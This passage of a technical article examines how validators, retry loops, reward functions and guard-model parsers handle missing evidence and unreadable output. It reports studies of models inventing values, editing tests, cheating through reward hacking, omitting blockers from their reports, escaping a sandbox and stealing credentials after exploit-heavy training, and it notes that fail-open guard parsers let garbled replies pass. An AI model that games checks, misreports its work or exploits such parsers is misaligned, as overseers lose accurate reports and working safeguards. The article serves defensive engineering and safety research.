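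On the tickets, Opus refused more usefully, by returning valid JSON in its own format, `{"status": "insufficient_data", "reason": ...}`. A strict validator still rejects this because it breaks the required schema, but code can read it. The shop could skip the retries and hold the ticket for staff whenever the status is `insufficient_data`. It couldn't count on Opus to use the same field names every time, so the schema should include the refusal object.

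### How a retry loop selects inventions

A retry loop can turn occasional inventions into frequent ones without any change in the model. Consider a hypothetical model that, when the evidence is missing, gives an honest refusal 80% of the time and invents a valid value 20% of the time. The validator rejects every refusal, and the loop asks again until something passes. If f is the chance of an invention on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that K attempts end in an invention is:

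1 − (1 − f)^K

For four attempts, this is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Here is what would happen to 100 unanswerable requests:

| Attempts allowed | Inventions accepted | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 59 | 41 |
| 11 | 91 | 9 |

The last row matches Narrative's limit of ten retries. The model is equally honest in every row. The loop throws away each honest answer and keeps the first invention, while the falling error count makes the pipeline look more reliable. (Whether training can teach a model to get past validators is a separate question.)

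Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the same 20% average comes from two equal groups of requests, one where the model invents a value 40% of the time and one where it never does. Four attempts would then end in an invented value about 44% of the time. With a model that always refuses, as Haiku did, the shop would make four calls and still get an error.

An error message such as "sentiment: field required" could also make invention more likely on the next attempt, because it doesn't indicate that missing evidence is an acceptable answer. Usman didn't test retries, but if Opus kept inventing reactions to the posts at its first-attempt rate of 13%, four independent attempts would produce at least one invention 43% of the time. Retries could therefore lead even a fairly honest model to invent values often.

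### Escape values

GPT-5.5 used the escape value every time, and Opus used it in 91% of its answers. Eight of the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction at least 92% of the time, and the ninth, Gemma 4 26B, invented one 60% of the time.

With required fields, Haiku refused every time, which at least raised an error. Adding an escape value was worse in one respect, because Haiku then invented reactions 58% of the time. A team that added the escape value would see fewer format errors and might not notice that much of the new data was false.

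Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which prevented them from refusing in prose. Without an escape value, 98% to 100% of their answers contained inventions, which was almost inevitable because the sentiment list had no honest option. But the rate was 100% for all five models even when the schema allowed an escape value. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, or null for the themes or the quote. They used the escape value 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

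Usman reads this as the models "declining" to use the escape value when doing so would mean giving no answer. Twelve outputs from two models are weak evidence for that. It may just be harder to guess how controversial a post is than whether people liked it.

Small models can use a legal escape value in other settings. The Qwen3 models in Lee's tool-choice test correctly chose "None" in 35.5% to 63.5% of cases under constrained decoding, which is still poor but far better than never. Lee's prompts included two worked examples that ended in "None". The task was also simpler, with one choice instead of several fields, so the examples may not explain the difference. Adding a few such examples to a prompt takes little work, so it is worth trying.

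Another approach is to have the model state whether it has the evidence before it answers. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only by calling a tool, such as a request for an account balance. The tool returned nothing usable. With a typical prompt, 14.10% of the replies were dishonest, meaning that they either gave a value without a warning or refused for a false reason. Adding one sentence that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering cut the figure to 0.87%. Of 688 questions, outcomes improved on 92 and worsened on one.

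These answers were in ordinary text, so the result may not apply to a required schema, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model. But the idea fits JSON well. A required `evidence_status` field at the top of the schema would make the guard report the status of the evidence before giving its verdict. Code could then ignore the verdict whenever the status was `FAILED`.

### Nullable fields

Even in OpenAI's strict mode, a developer can let a field hold either a normal value or null. Null works well for data that may be missing, such as a phone number. It works less well for a decision, because null could mean that the evidence is missing, that the question doesn't apply, or that the model skipped the field.

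A null value can also make the code fail open. Suppose the guard's output has a field called `fraud_signs`, and the code holds the refund if that field is true. Python treats null as false, so if the guard returns null because it couldn't tell whether there was fraud, the code pays the refund. A named value such as `insufficient_evidence` would count as true and hold the refund, but in a field called `is_safe` the same value would release it. The code therefore needs a separate branch for each value that means the guard couldn't decide.

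### Refusal objects

A reply in the forum thread recommends giving the model two schemas to choose from, one for the invoice and one for a refusal such as `insufficient_info`. The model then chooses once at the start and no longer has to use the escape value in every field to avoid inventing values. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside a field, such as `result`.

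A model that doesn't use escape values when it should may not use a refusal object either, and the reason in a refusal may be wrong. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a model gives lack of access to account balances as the reason, when the tool does provide balances but returned a corrupted one. Code can safely hold the refund when it receives a refusal object, but staff should check the stated reason before changing any permissions because of it.

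OpenAI also returns a separate `refusal` field when a model declines for safety reasons. Developers shouldn't rely on it to catch a model's statement that data is missing, because that isn't a safety refusal.

### Treating repeated refusal as an answer

If a model reports twice that the transcript is missing, it probably is, and the code can stop there and give the ticket and the model's explanation to a person. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a similar limit in a tool that turns plain-English requests into formal rules. After a failed check, the tool sends the model a description of the problem and asks for a new proposal. After three failures, it abandons the request and reports the problems to the user.

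A limit like this reduces the number of inventions but doesn't eliminate them, because the code can accept one before it reaches the limit. In the hypothetical example, the code still accepts 36 inventions per 100 requests if it stops after two refusals, and 20 if it stops after the first. The code also has to distinguish a refusal from a reply that merely has the wrong format, which should be retried. Searching for phrases such as "no transcript" will miss some refusals, and a second model that classifies them can also make mistakes. With constrained decoding, the code never receives a refusal unless the schema allows one.

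### Checking for the evidence first

In both of Usman's tests, ordinary code could have detected the missing input before calling the model. The posts came without replies, and the tickets included an explicit statement that there was no transcript. The shop could send such a ticket straight to staff. This check works with any model, but it can't catch gaps that only a careful reader would notice, as when a long transcript never mentions the delivery.

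Tools that report their failures clearly also help. In Sethi and colleagues' main test, none of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned an "ok" status with the value replaced by `[REDACTED]`. Developers should therefore make the lookup return an error instead of a placeholder. They can't leave this to the framework, since none of the nine popular agent frameworks in the study included instructions for the model on handling tool failures.

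### Obstacles left out of reports

Newer models don't always report what went wrong either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

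These results don't show how GPT-6.2 would do on Usman's test, because leaving an obstacle out of a report is different from inventing a value for a required field. The test scores may also overstate how well the models behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did.

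An agent that couldn't open the delivery record might propose a refund without mentioning the record, which could affect the shop in much the same way. Because the application ran the lookup, it can detect the failure and hold any refund that depends on that lookup, even if the agent's report omits it.

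## Whether training teaches models to exploit validators

A model that invents a value to fill a required field has put the format ahead of the truth, but it hasn't found a flaw in the validator. Two stronger claims are that a model can find a checker's weakness while working on a task, and that training can reward such exploits until they become a habit. The evidence for both is good when the checker is a set of tests for code, but much weaker when it is a schema validator.

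### Exploits found during a single task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for tasks from two standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In some versions they altered one expected result, and in others they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

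On large, multi-file tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, single-file problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs or made every comparison return true.

Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, as a retry loop does, raised the average cheating rate on the large conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting them stop and flag the task for a person, which works like an escape value, cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the short conflicting problems, a stricter prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its rate from 92% to 1%.

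Those models date from 2025, but newer ones also cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a June 2026 review in which the coding-tool company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on one benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had run in the same setup. The studies in the survey have mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

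### How a validator becomes a reward

ImpossibleBench tested finished models, so it can't show where the cheating came from. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same prompt several times, a scorer rates each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A validator can be the scorer, giving 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

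*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. If each is worth a point, a wrong answer in the right format still earns one point. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

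A format reward of this kind soon stops having much effect. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a related project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, typically reached the maximum format reward within about 60 training steps. Many training methods compare each answer with the average for its group, so a point that every answer earns cancels out, and only differences in accuracy still affect training.

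Rewards with more parts give a model more ways to gain points without solving the task. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Luv Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy is to make the other rewards depend on a correct answer.

Some developers reward schema validity directly. One of the rewards in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is 1 for valid JSON with all the required fields and types, 0.5 for valid JSON that breaks the schema, and 0 for anything else. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses similar rewards, but warns that they can't distinguish text based on the prompt from "generic filler that happens to pass the schema check", so it adds a language model to judge the content.

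*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured outputs from models that read images, used a reward that covered both validity and correct values. Training made a 3-billion-parameter model's outputs much more likely to satisfy the schema but only slightly more accurate. This suggests that the format is easier to learn than the correct values, though it isn't reward hacking, since accuracy also rose.

### When an error counts as a pass

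Suppose a model in training solves a task honestly 20% of the time. It can also write an output that makes the checker error out 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume that honest attempts never cause errors and that failed attempts to break the checker score zero. The developer has to decide how to score an error:

| An error counts as | Average reward for an honest attempt | Average reward for trying to break the checker |
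|---|---|---|
| A pass | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A failure | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the checker fails open. Breaking it yields 4.5 times as much reward as doing the task, so training pushes the model toward breaking it. Training has the opposite effect in the second row, where the checker fails closed.

A developer could also leave errors out of training. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) does this with badly formatted responses, even those with correct answers. In the example, this would remove the reward for breaking the checker, but 90% of the attempts would have no effect on the model, so training would do little to discourage them.

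However, some errors aren't the model's fault. A checker may crash because the wrong software is installed, and scoring that crash as a failure penalizes good work. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports setup failures separately instead of scoring them as zero. A reasonable rule is to leave errors unscored if they clearly began before the checker saw the output, and to score the rest as failures.

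Researchers have seen models learn from rewards that fail open. In an early version of *S1-VL* (2026), a model for reasoning about scientific images received a perfect tool-use score if it made no tool calls, and it learned never to use its tools. The developers fixed this by giving a score of zero when the model made no calls and adding a bonus when it made at least one.

*Gaia2* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like text into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to pass wrong results. An extra check on the style of the calls stopped this.

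### Wrong answers that pass cleanly

Failing closed helps only if the checker detects the problem. Suppose the same model can write a plausible but wrong output that the checker accepts 80% of the time. That output earns 0.8, four times the reward for honest work, regardless of how the developer scores errors. If the checker validates only the schema, almost any well-formed refund will pass.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers for JSON tool calls on 500 incorrect calls at a time, adding one check after another:

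| Checks so far | Incorrect calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Tool name is right | 74.8% |
| Argument values are right | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Nothing but one JSON object | 0% |

The percentages depend heavily on how many bad calls of each kind Ray generated, so they don't predict error rates in real pipelines. Ray then trained a simple learning program, not a language model, to choose among ready-made outputs using only the rewards as feedback. With a weak checker, the program earned the maximum reward even though only about 18% of its choices were correct, compared with about 92% with the strict checker.

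*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why a rising reward can be misleading. Let p be the share of outputs the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% during training while q rises from 20% to 60%. Correct outputs then fall from 40% to 32%, even though the reward has gone up.

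No one can tell from the training logs whether training has taught a model to exploit its validator. Moya and colleagues compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The validator gives the same rewards in both, so the logs look the same, and no monitor that relies on them can distinguish the two cases.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results in training, 95.2% were correct. This benefit from partial audits is the more useful result. The low accuracy without audits is weak evidence of how often models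 learn to cheat, because the researchers designed the task to make cheating easy and even included accepted wrong answers in the model's starting examples.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the shop's guard. They trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why a policy allowed or blocked an agent's action. A program could work out exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers knew how accurate each explanation was.

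Training on this exact score raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.871. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while true accuracy fell to 0.667. Another checker rewarded only the right verdict. The model quickly reached the maximum score, and 137 of the 150 training steps then taught it nothing.

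For a given amount of misranking, checkers that were too lenient did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that were too strict. When the team repeated the work with different software and models, the padding exploit did much less damage, but lenient checkers were still worse. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the strict side, which is the training equivalent of failing closed.

Overly strict checking can also harm training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers with systematic errors, including one that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the effects ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which effect occurred.

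*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it doesn't examine which errors cause which outcomes. Robustness probably depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors, which is possible only if they follow a pattern. With a 5% random error rate, Arunkumar and colleagues' model did almost as well as with the exact checker. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a weak checker credited medical answers for meeting specific criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that were in fact unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

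Tool-using agents can also satisfy every format rule while doing the job badly. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), one reward gave credit for making the right tool calls but did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance without answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls solved the problem.

### When exploits become habits

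Evidence that training creates a habit must come from tasks other than the ones that rewarded the exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides some by training an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests and then measuring cheating on separate tasks from ImpossibleBench. Training the model beforehand to have a particular character and values did not prevent reward hacking.

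Anthropic published an influential study of this in November 2025, using coding environments from its production training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat on these tasks drastically increased other bad behavior, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable worked better, perhaps because the model then learned to follow an instruction rather than to break a rule. Rogero notes that this method has known gaps.

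In a larger follow-up from August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. This is strong evidence that a model that learns to exploit its training environments can carry the habit into new settings. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward exploits.

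The same model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving. That could be reassuring for deployed pipelines, which give no rewards. But a validator that replies "rejected, try again" closely resembles a grader, and the study doesn't show how the model would respond to such a validator.

Models trained with an imperfect checker do not always learn to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the test file that checked the answer, and let them edit both. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle.

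### Training on accepted logs

A deployed model's weights don't change when a validator rejects its output, but a model with persistent memory can still carry an exploit from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that kept notes across games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

Models may also learn to exploit validators more slowly, through logged outputs. A company may save the outputs that passed its validator and use them to fine-tune the next version of its model, or a smaller and cheaper one. To test this practice, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, although nobody had asked it to.

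The researchers fine-tuned models on this data and then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, now cheated on 96.3% of puzzles. On HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, the share of its passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, still hardly cheated. Right after fine-tuning, cheating on the puzzle was close to zero in every model, so a test at that point would have missed the problem. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

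The shop's logs could have a similar flaw. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund requests lack the necessary evidence, and the model, like the hypothetical one in the discussion of retries, refuses honestly 80% of the time. If the pipeline allows four attempts, it accepts invented evidence for about 12 of the 20. If the other 980 outputs are correct, inventions make up about 1.2% of the log, coincidentally the same share as in Khalifa and colleagues' data. The log contains none of the honest refusals, so every example of a request without evidence trains the next model to invent some.

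Repeated rounds of this can make a rare exploit dominant. Return to the model that solves a task 20% of the time and can break the checker 90% of the time. Suppose that it initially tries to break the checker in 1% of its outputs, errors count as passes, and each new version exactly imitates the accepted outputs of the last:

| Rounds of retraining | Outputs that try to break the checker | Accepted | Correct |
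|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 1% |

If errors count as failures, these attempts never enter the log and disappear after one round. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but the effect should be in the same direction. A team that trains on its logs should exclude any output whose check failed to run, keep honest refusals as good examples, and compare a sample of accepted outputs with the facts. For example, the shop could check whether parcels its agent called lost later turned up.

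### From code tests to schema validators

Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where a model can often read, run or edit the tests. LEGO-RL reports that before defenses were added, agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and read the project's history, which could contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. A schema validator usually runs where the model can't reach it, so the model controls only its own output and can't use many of these exploits.

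But a model can pass a schema validator by inventing a value, so training on schema validity alone would probably lead it to invent values more often rather than attack the validator. The evidence applies better to checks that run on the model's own machine, crash on unusual input, or use another language model as a judge.

There appears to be no published study that trained a language model with a schema validator as its only reward and then tested whether it exploited other validators. (PhantomFill covered only finished models.)

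An experiment to settle the question could start with identical copies of one model and a set of extraction tasks with known answers. In a fifth of the tasks, the input would lack the necessary evidence, and the schema would include an escape value. Each copy would receive a different reward:

- One point for any output that satisfies the schema.
- The same, but with validator errors also counted as passes.
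- One point only if the output satisfies the schema and the values are correct, with the escape value counted as correct when the evidence is missing.
- No further training, as a baseline.

The researchers would then test every copy on new schemas and a different validator, and count invented values, uses of the escape value and validator errors. If the first copy invented more values on the new schemas than the third copy and the baseline, training on validity would have taught it a general habit of inventing values. If it invented more only on the training schemas, the effect would be narrower. If the second copy caused more validator errors than the first, that would show it had learned to break validators. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several models, since the damage in Arunkumar and colleagues' work varied widely between setups. They should also run a version that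 fine-tunes on accepted logs, because a company with a deployed pipeline is more likely to do that than to run reinforcement learning.

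## Unreadable verdicts from guard models and judges

Code, often only a few lines long, converts a guard model's text reply into a yes or a no. This code also determines how an unreadable reply is treated, before any fallback rule can apply. If it treats an empty reply as "safe", the pipeline fails open without raising an error. Researchers use similar code to read the verdicts of judges, language models that grade other models' outputs, and an unreadable verdict can distort a published safety score.

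### Reading a verdict from text

Guard models don't share an output format. *DARWIN* (2026) tests six of them and needs a separate parsing rule for each. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe". Granite Guardian gives a score of "yes" or "no", where "yes" means unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard writes the code `sec` for safe content and a different code for each kind of risk. If a developer replaced Llama Guard with Granite Guardian but kept searching for the word "unsafe", the search would never find it and the pipeline would let everything through.

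A keyword search for "safe" also matches "unsafe". *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes the same bug in a judge that marked trivia answers as "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT". The first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted and none incorrect, a perfect initial score for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers found this so implausible that they looked for a bug. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

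Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, use a more elaborate parser with four stages:

1. It searches the verdict line for "unsafe", then for "safe".
2. If it finds neither, it looks for variants such as "not safe" or "deemed safe".
3. If that fails, it uses the judge's score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means unsafe, and 4 or 5 means safe.
4. If the verdict is still unclear, it asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the reply.

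As described, the first stage would misread "Verdict: not safe" as safe because it would find "safe" on the line, and the stage that handles "not safe" would not run.

Here is how three simple rules treat replies that aren't proper verdicts:

| Guard's reply | Pass unless it contains "unsafe" | Pass if it contains the whole word "safe" | Parse as JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Blocks | Error |
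| `uns` (cut off) | Passes | Blocks | Error |
| "I can't help with that." | Passes | Blocks | Error |
| "This is not safe." | Passes | Passes | Error |
| "This is not unsafe." | Blocks | Blocks | Error |

The first rule fails open on any unrecognized reply. The second usually fails closed but still mishandles a negation. A rule that passes only the exact reply "safe" would block all five. JSON parsing produces an error instead of a guessed verdict, and the code that handles the error determines whether the check fails open or closed.

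Some unreadable replies are more worrying than an empty one. Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that two of ten guard models sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying a request. Under the first rule, such a reply passes unless it includes the word "unsafe".

Enforcing a schema prevents most unreadable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges compared two answers and had to reply "A", "B" or "tie". When they replied in plain text, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of the other's. The paper attributes this to a generation bug and adds that any judge whose replies can reach the length cap will cause parse errors. With an enforced schema, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. The paper recommends enforcing a schema in all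 such benchmarks, which is sensible as long as the schema includes an escape value.

### Reading the label probabilities

Code can also get a verdict without having the guard write anything, by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the verdict belongs. *DARWIN* does this with Google's ShieldGemma, using "Yes" and "No". This method needs only one pass through the model, and there is no written reply that could be empty or cut off. However, one label is nearly always more probable than the other, so the comparison gives a verdict even when the model would have written something else.

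Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Unread or Unenforced?* while testing Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. One of the two guards writes two line breaks before its verdict, but their code read the label probabilities at the first token, where they were close to zero. The code therefore reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

Made-up numbers show how this can happen:

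| Where the code looks | "safe" | "unsafe" | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, where a line break belongs | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | Safe |
| The token where the verdict belongs | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Unsafe |

The code makes the same comparison in both rows, and only the sum shows that the first verdict is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average sum for every run and treat a value well below 1 as a format failure. (This sum is the feasible mass Z from constrained decoding, with the two labels as the only legal tokens.)

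An average is enough to catch a mistake that affects every prompt, as this one did. A deployed guard should check the sum for each request, because an average of 0.95 could mean that 5% of requests had no usable verdict. The shop could treat any verdict with a sum below, say, 0.9 as unreadable and hold the refund.

The code also has to look up the right token. Many models have separate tokens for "unsafe" with and without a space in front, and the wrong one may have almost no probability. The sum would reveal this mistake too. But a sum near 1 doesn't show that the verdict is correct or that the guard gave it a high probability, since 0.50 and 0.49 also add up to almost 1. Some developers can't use this method because they can't see the model's raw scores. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used their judges through an API that didn't provide them.

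### Defaults in guard libraries and services

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library lets developers call many different guards in the same way. Each guard has a wrapper that converts the guard's output into a common result, whose `valid` field is true if the content may pass. The current documentation describes different defaults for different guards.

The wrapper for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, fails closed. WildGuard classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. According to the *WildGuard* page, `valid` is false if the verdict on the request is missing, or if a response was supplied and its harm verdict can't be parsed. In either case the wrapper also sets a `parse_failure` flag, so an application can tell an unreadable verdict from a harmful request. A missing refusal line affects neither `valid`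 nor the flag. The wrapper for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard* also fails closed and sets the flag when it can't parse a verdict.

The *Llama Guard* wrapper uses the first rule in the table of replies. It sets `valid` to false if the text contains "unsafe" and to true otherwise, so an empty or garbled reply passes. The page doesn't mention a parse-failure flag. A team that switched from WildGuard to Llama Guard would go from failing closed to failing open, and might not notice because the two wrappers return the same kind of result.

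This may rarely matter in ordinary traffic, because Llama Guard's format is so simple. It matters more if an attacker can make the guard produce malformed output. The wrapper also returns the raw text in a field called `explanation`, so an application can ignore `valid` and let content through only if that text, stripped of surrounding whitespace, is exactly "safe".

These defaults can also affect published scores. The library's benchmark tables appear to use the `valid` field, so an unreadable verdict on a harmless request would count as a false alarm for WildGuard and as a correct answer for Llama Guard. On OR-Bench, a test of how often guards reject harmless requests, the tables list false-alarm rates of 78.9% for WildGuard and 12.6% for Llama Guard. Most of that gap probably comes from the models' judgments, but the tables don't include the number of unreadable verdicts.

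Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* documents a guardrail in which a language model checks whether a user's message is safe. The guardrail's `fail_open` setting controls what happens if that model has an error. The default, `false`, blocks the conversation, while `true` skips the guardrail. If the developer supplies a custom policy, the service ignores this setting and uses the policy's own `fail_open` value, so someone who checks only the guardrail's setting could wrongly think it fails closed. The page also doesn't define an "LLM error", so a developer should test whether the setting covers a reply that arrives but is unreadable.

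Other products handle different kinds of failure differently. One is the AISIX AI gateway, which sits between an application and its models and checks the traffic. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, the gateway holds back any streamed response that a guardrail has to check. If the response exceeds a size limit, 262,144 bytes by default, the gateway blocks it unless the operator has chosen to fail open. On two of its routes, the gateway also removes any part of the held response that it can't read. If nothing readable remains, it refuses the whole response, even if the operator has set `fail_open` to true.

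The gateway labels that refusal `unscannable_body`, which distinguishes it from refusals of responses that broke a policy or were too long. Like Kubernetes' labels for rejected requests, this label lets an operator tell a strict check from a broken one. The shop could label its blocked refunds the same way.

A guardrail that fails closed protects only the traffic it checks. The same gateway never checks uploaded or downloaded files, and its usage records don't show that these files were skipped.

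### Research code that assumes safety

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to break its safety rules. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector that splits a long input into segments and has a worker model classify each one as malicious or safe. Splitting makes it harder to hide an attack in a long document. With GPT-5.2, the detector caught 98.0% of 400 attacks, compared with 59.57% for GPT-5.2 alone.

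The code tries to parse each worker's reply as JSON and then as a Python dictionary. If both attempts fail, it records the segment as safe, with a confidence of 0 and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." A further step replaces any mention of parse failures in the explanations. The log therefore looks as if a model had examined the segment and found nothing wrong. The detector's list of final verdicts includes "ERROR", but the parsing step never produces it.

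Later stages make up for this only in part:

- One malicious segment is enough to flag the whole input. This helps if the attack also shows in another segment whose verdict is readable. Inputs under 200 characters have only one segment, so they get no such backup.
- Fixed rules search the whole text for signs of weapons instructions. If the input was encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, further rules look for jailbreak keywords or unreadable text. These rules catch only the attacks they describe.
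- Overlapping segments would give some passages a second reader. The main text describes overlapping segments, but the appendix defines them as contiguous, with no overlap.

None of these stages responds to the parse failure itself. The confidence of 0 doesn't reveal the failure either, because the detector initially gives that score to every input without a malicious segment, including those with readable verdicts. Another rule can change a malicious verdict to safe if the text looks like a report about an attack.

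With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, the detector missed 30 of the 400 attacks. Shavit doesn't report how many of these misses, if any, came from unreadable replies. An attacker who could make the worker garble its reply could easily get past the detector.

A reasonable argument for the default is that treating every unreadable reply as malicious would block many harmless documents. If 1% of replies are unreadable and a harmless document has 20 segments, about 18% of such documents would be blocked (1 − 0.99^20). But the detector could retry the unreadable segment and, if that failed, return "ERROR" for the whole input so that the application could apply its own fallback rule.

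*CourtGuard* (2026) also assumes safety in some cases. It compares its own guard with others, including x-Guard, which should put "safe" or "unsafe" inside a tag. If the tags are incomplete, the evaluation code searches for category codes. If x-Guard instead writes a long, educational analysis with no category codes, the verdict counts as safe, which is scored as a miss when the prompt was harmful. This scoring is fair if a deployed x-Guard would also let the prompt through, but a version that failed closed would have blocked it.

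*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead counts an unreadable verdict, recorded as "unknown", as a safety failure by the tested model. It sends models the same prompts many times and has GPT-4o-mini label each reply. The labeling prompt asks for JSON, but nothing enforces the format. The code strips any code fence, parses the first JSON object, and corrects common variations in field names. If that fails, it searches the text for one of the permitted labels, and it records "unknown" only if it finds none.

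None of the 72,620 verdicts were unknown, so the choice made no difference to the results. This shows that a judge can be very reliable without an enforced schema. But the last search could hide some problems, since it could match the label `harmful` in a reply such as "this is not harmful". Broadwater doesn't report how many verdicts came from that search, though a manual check of 100 random verdicts provides some reassurance.

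### Failures vary by language and prompt

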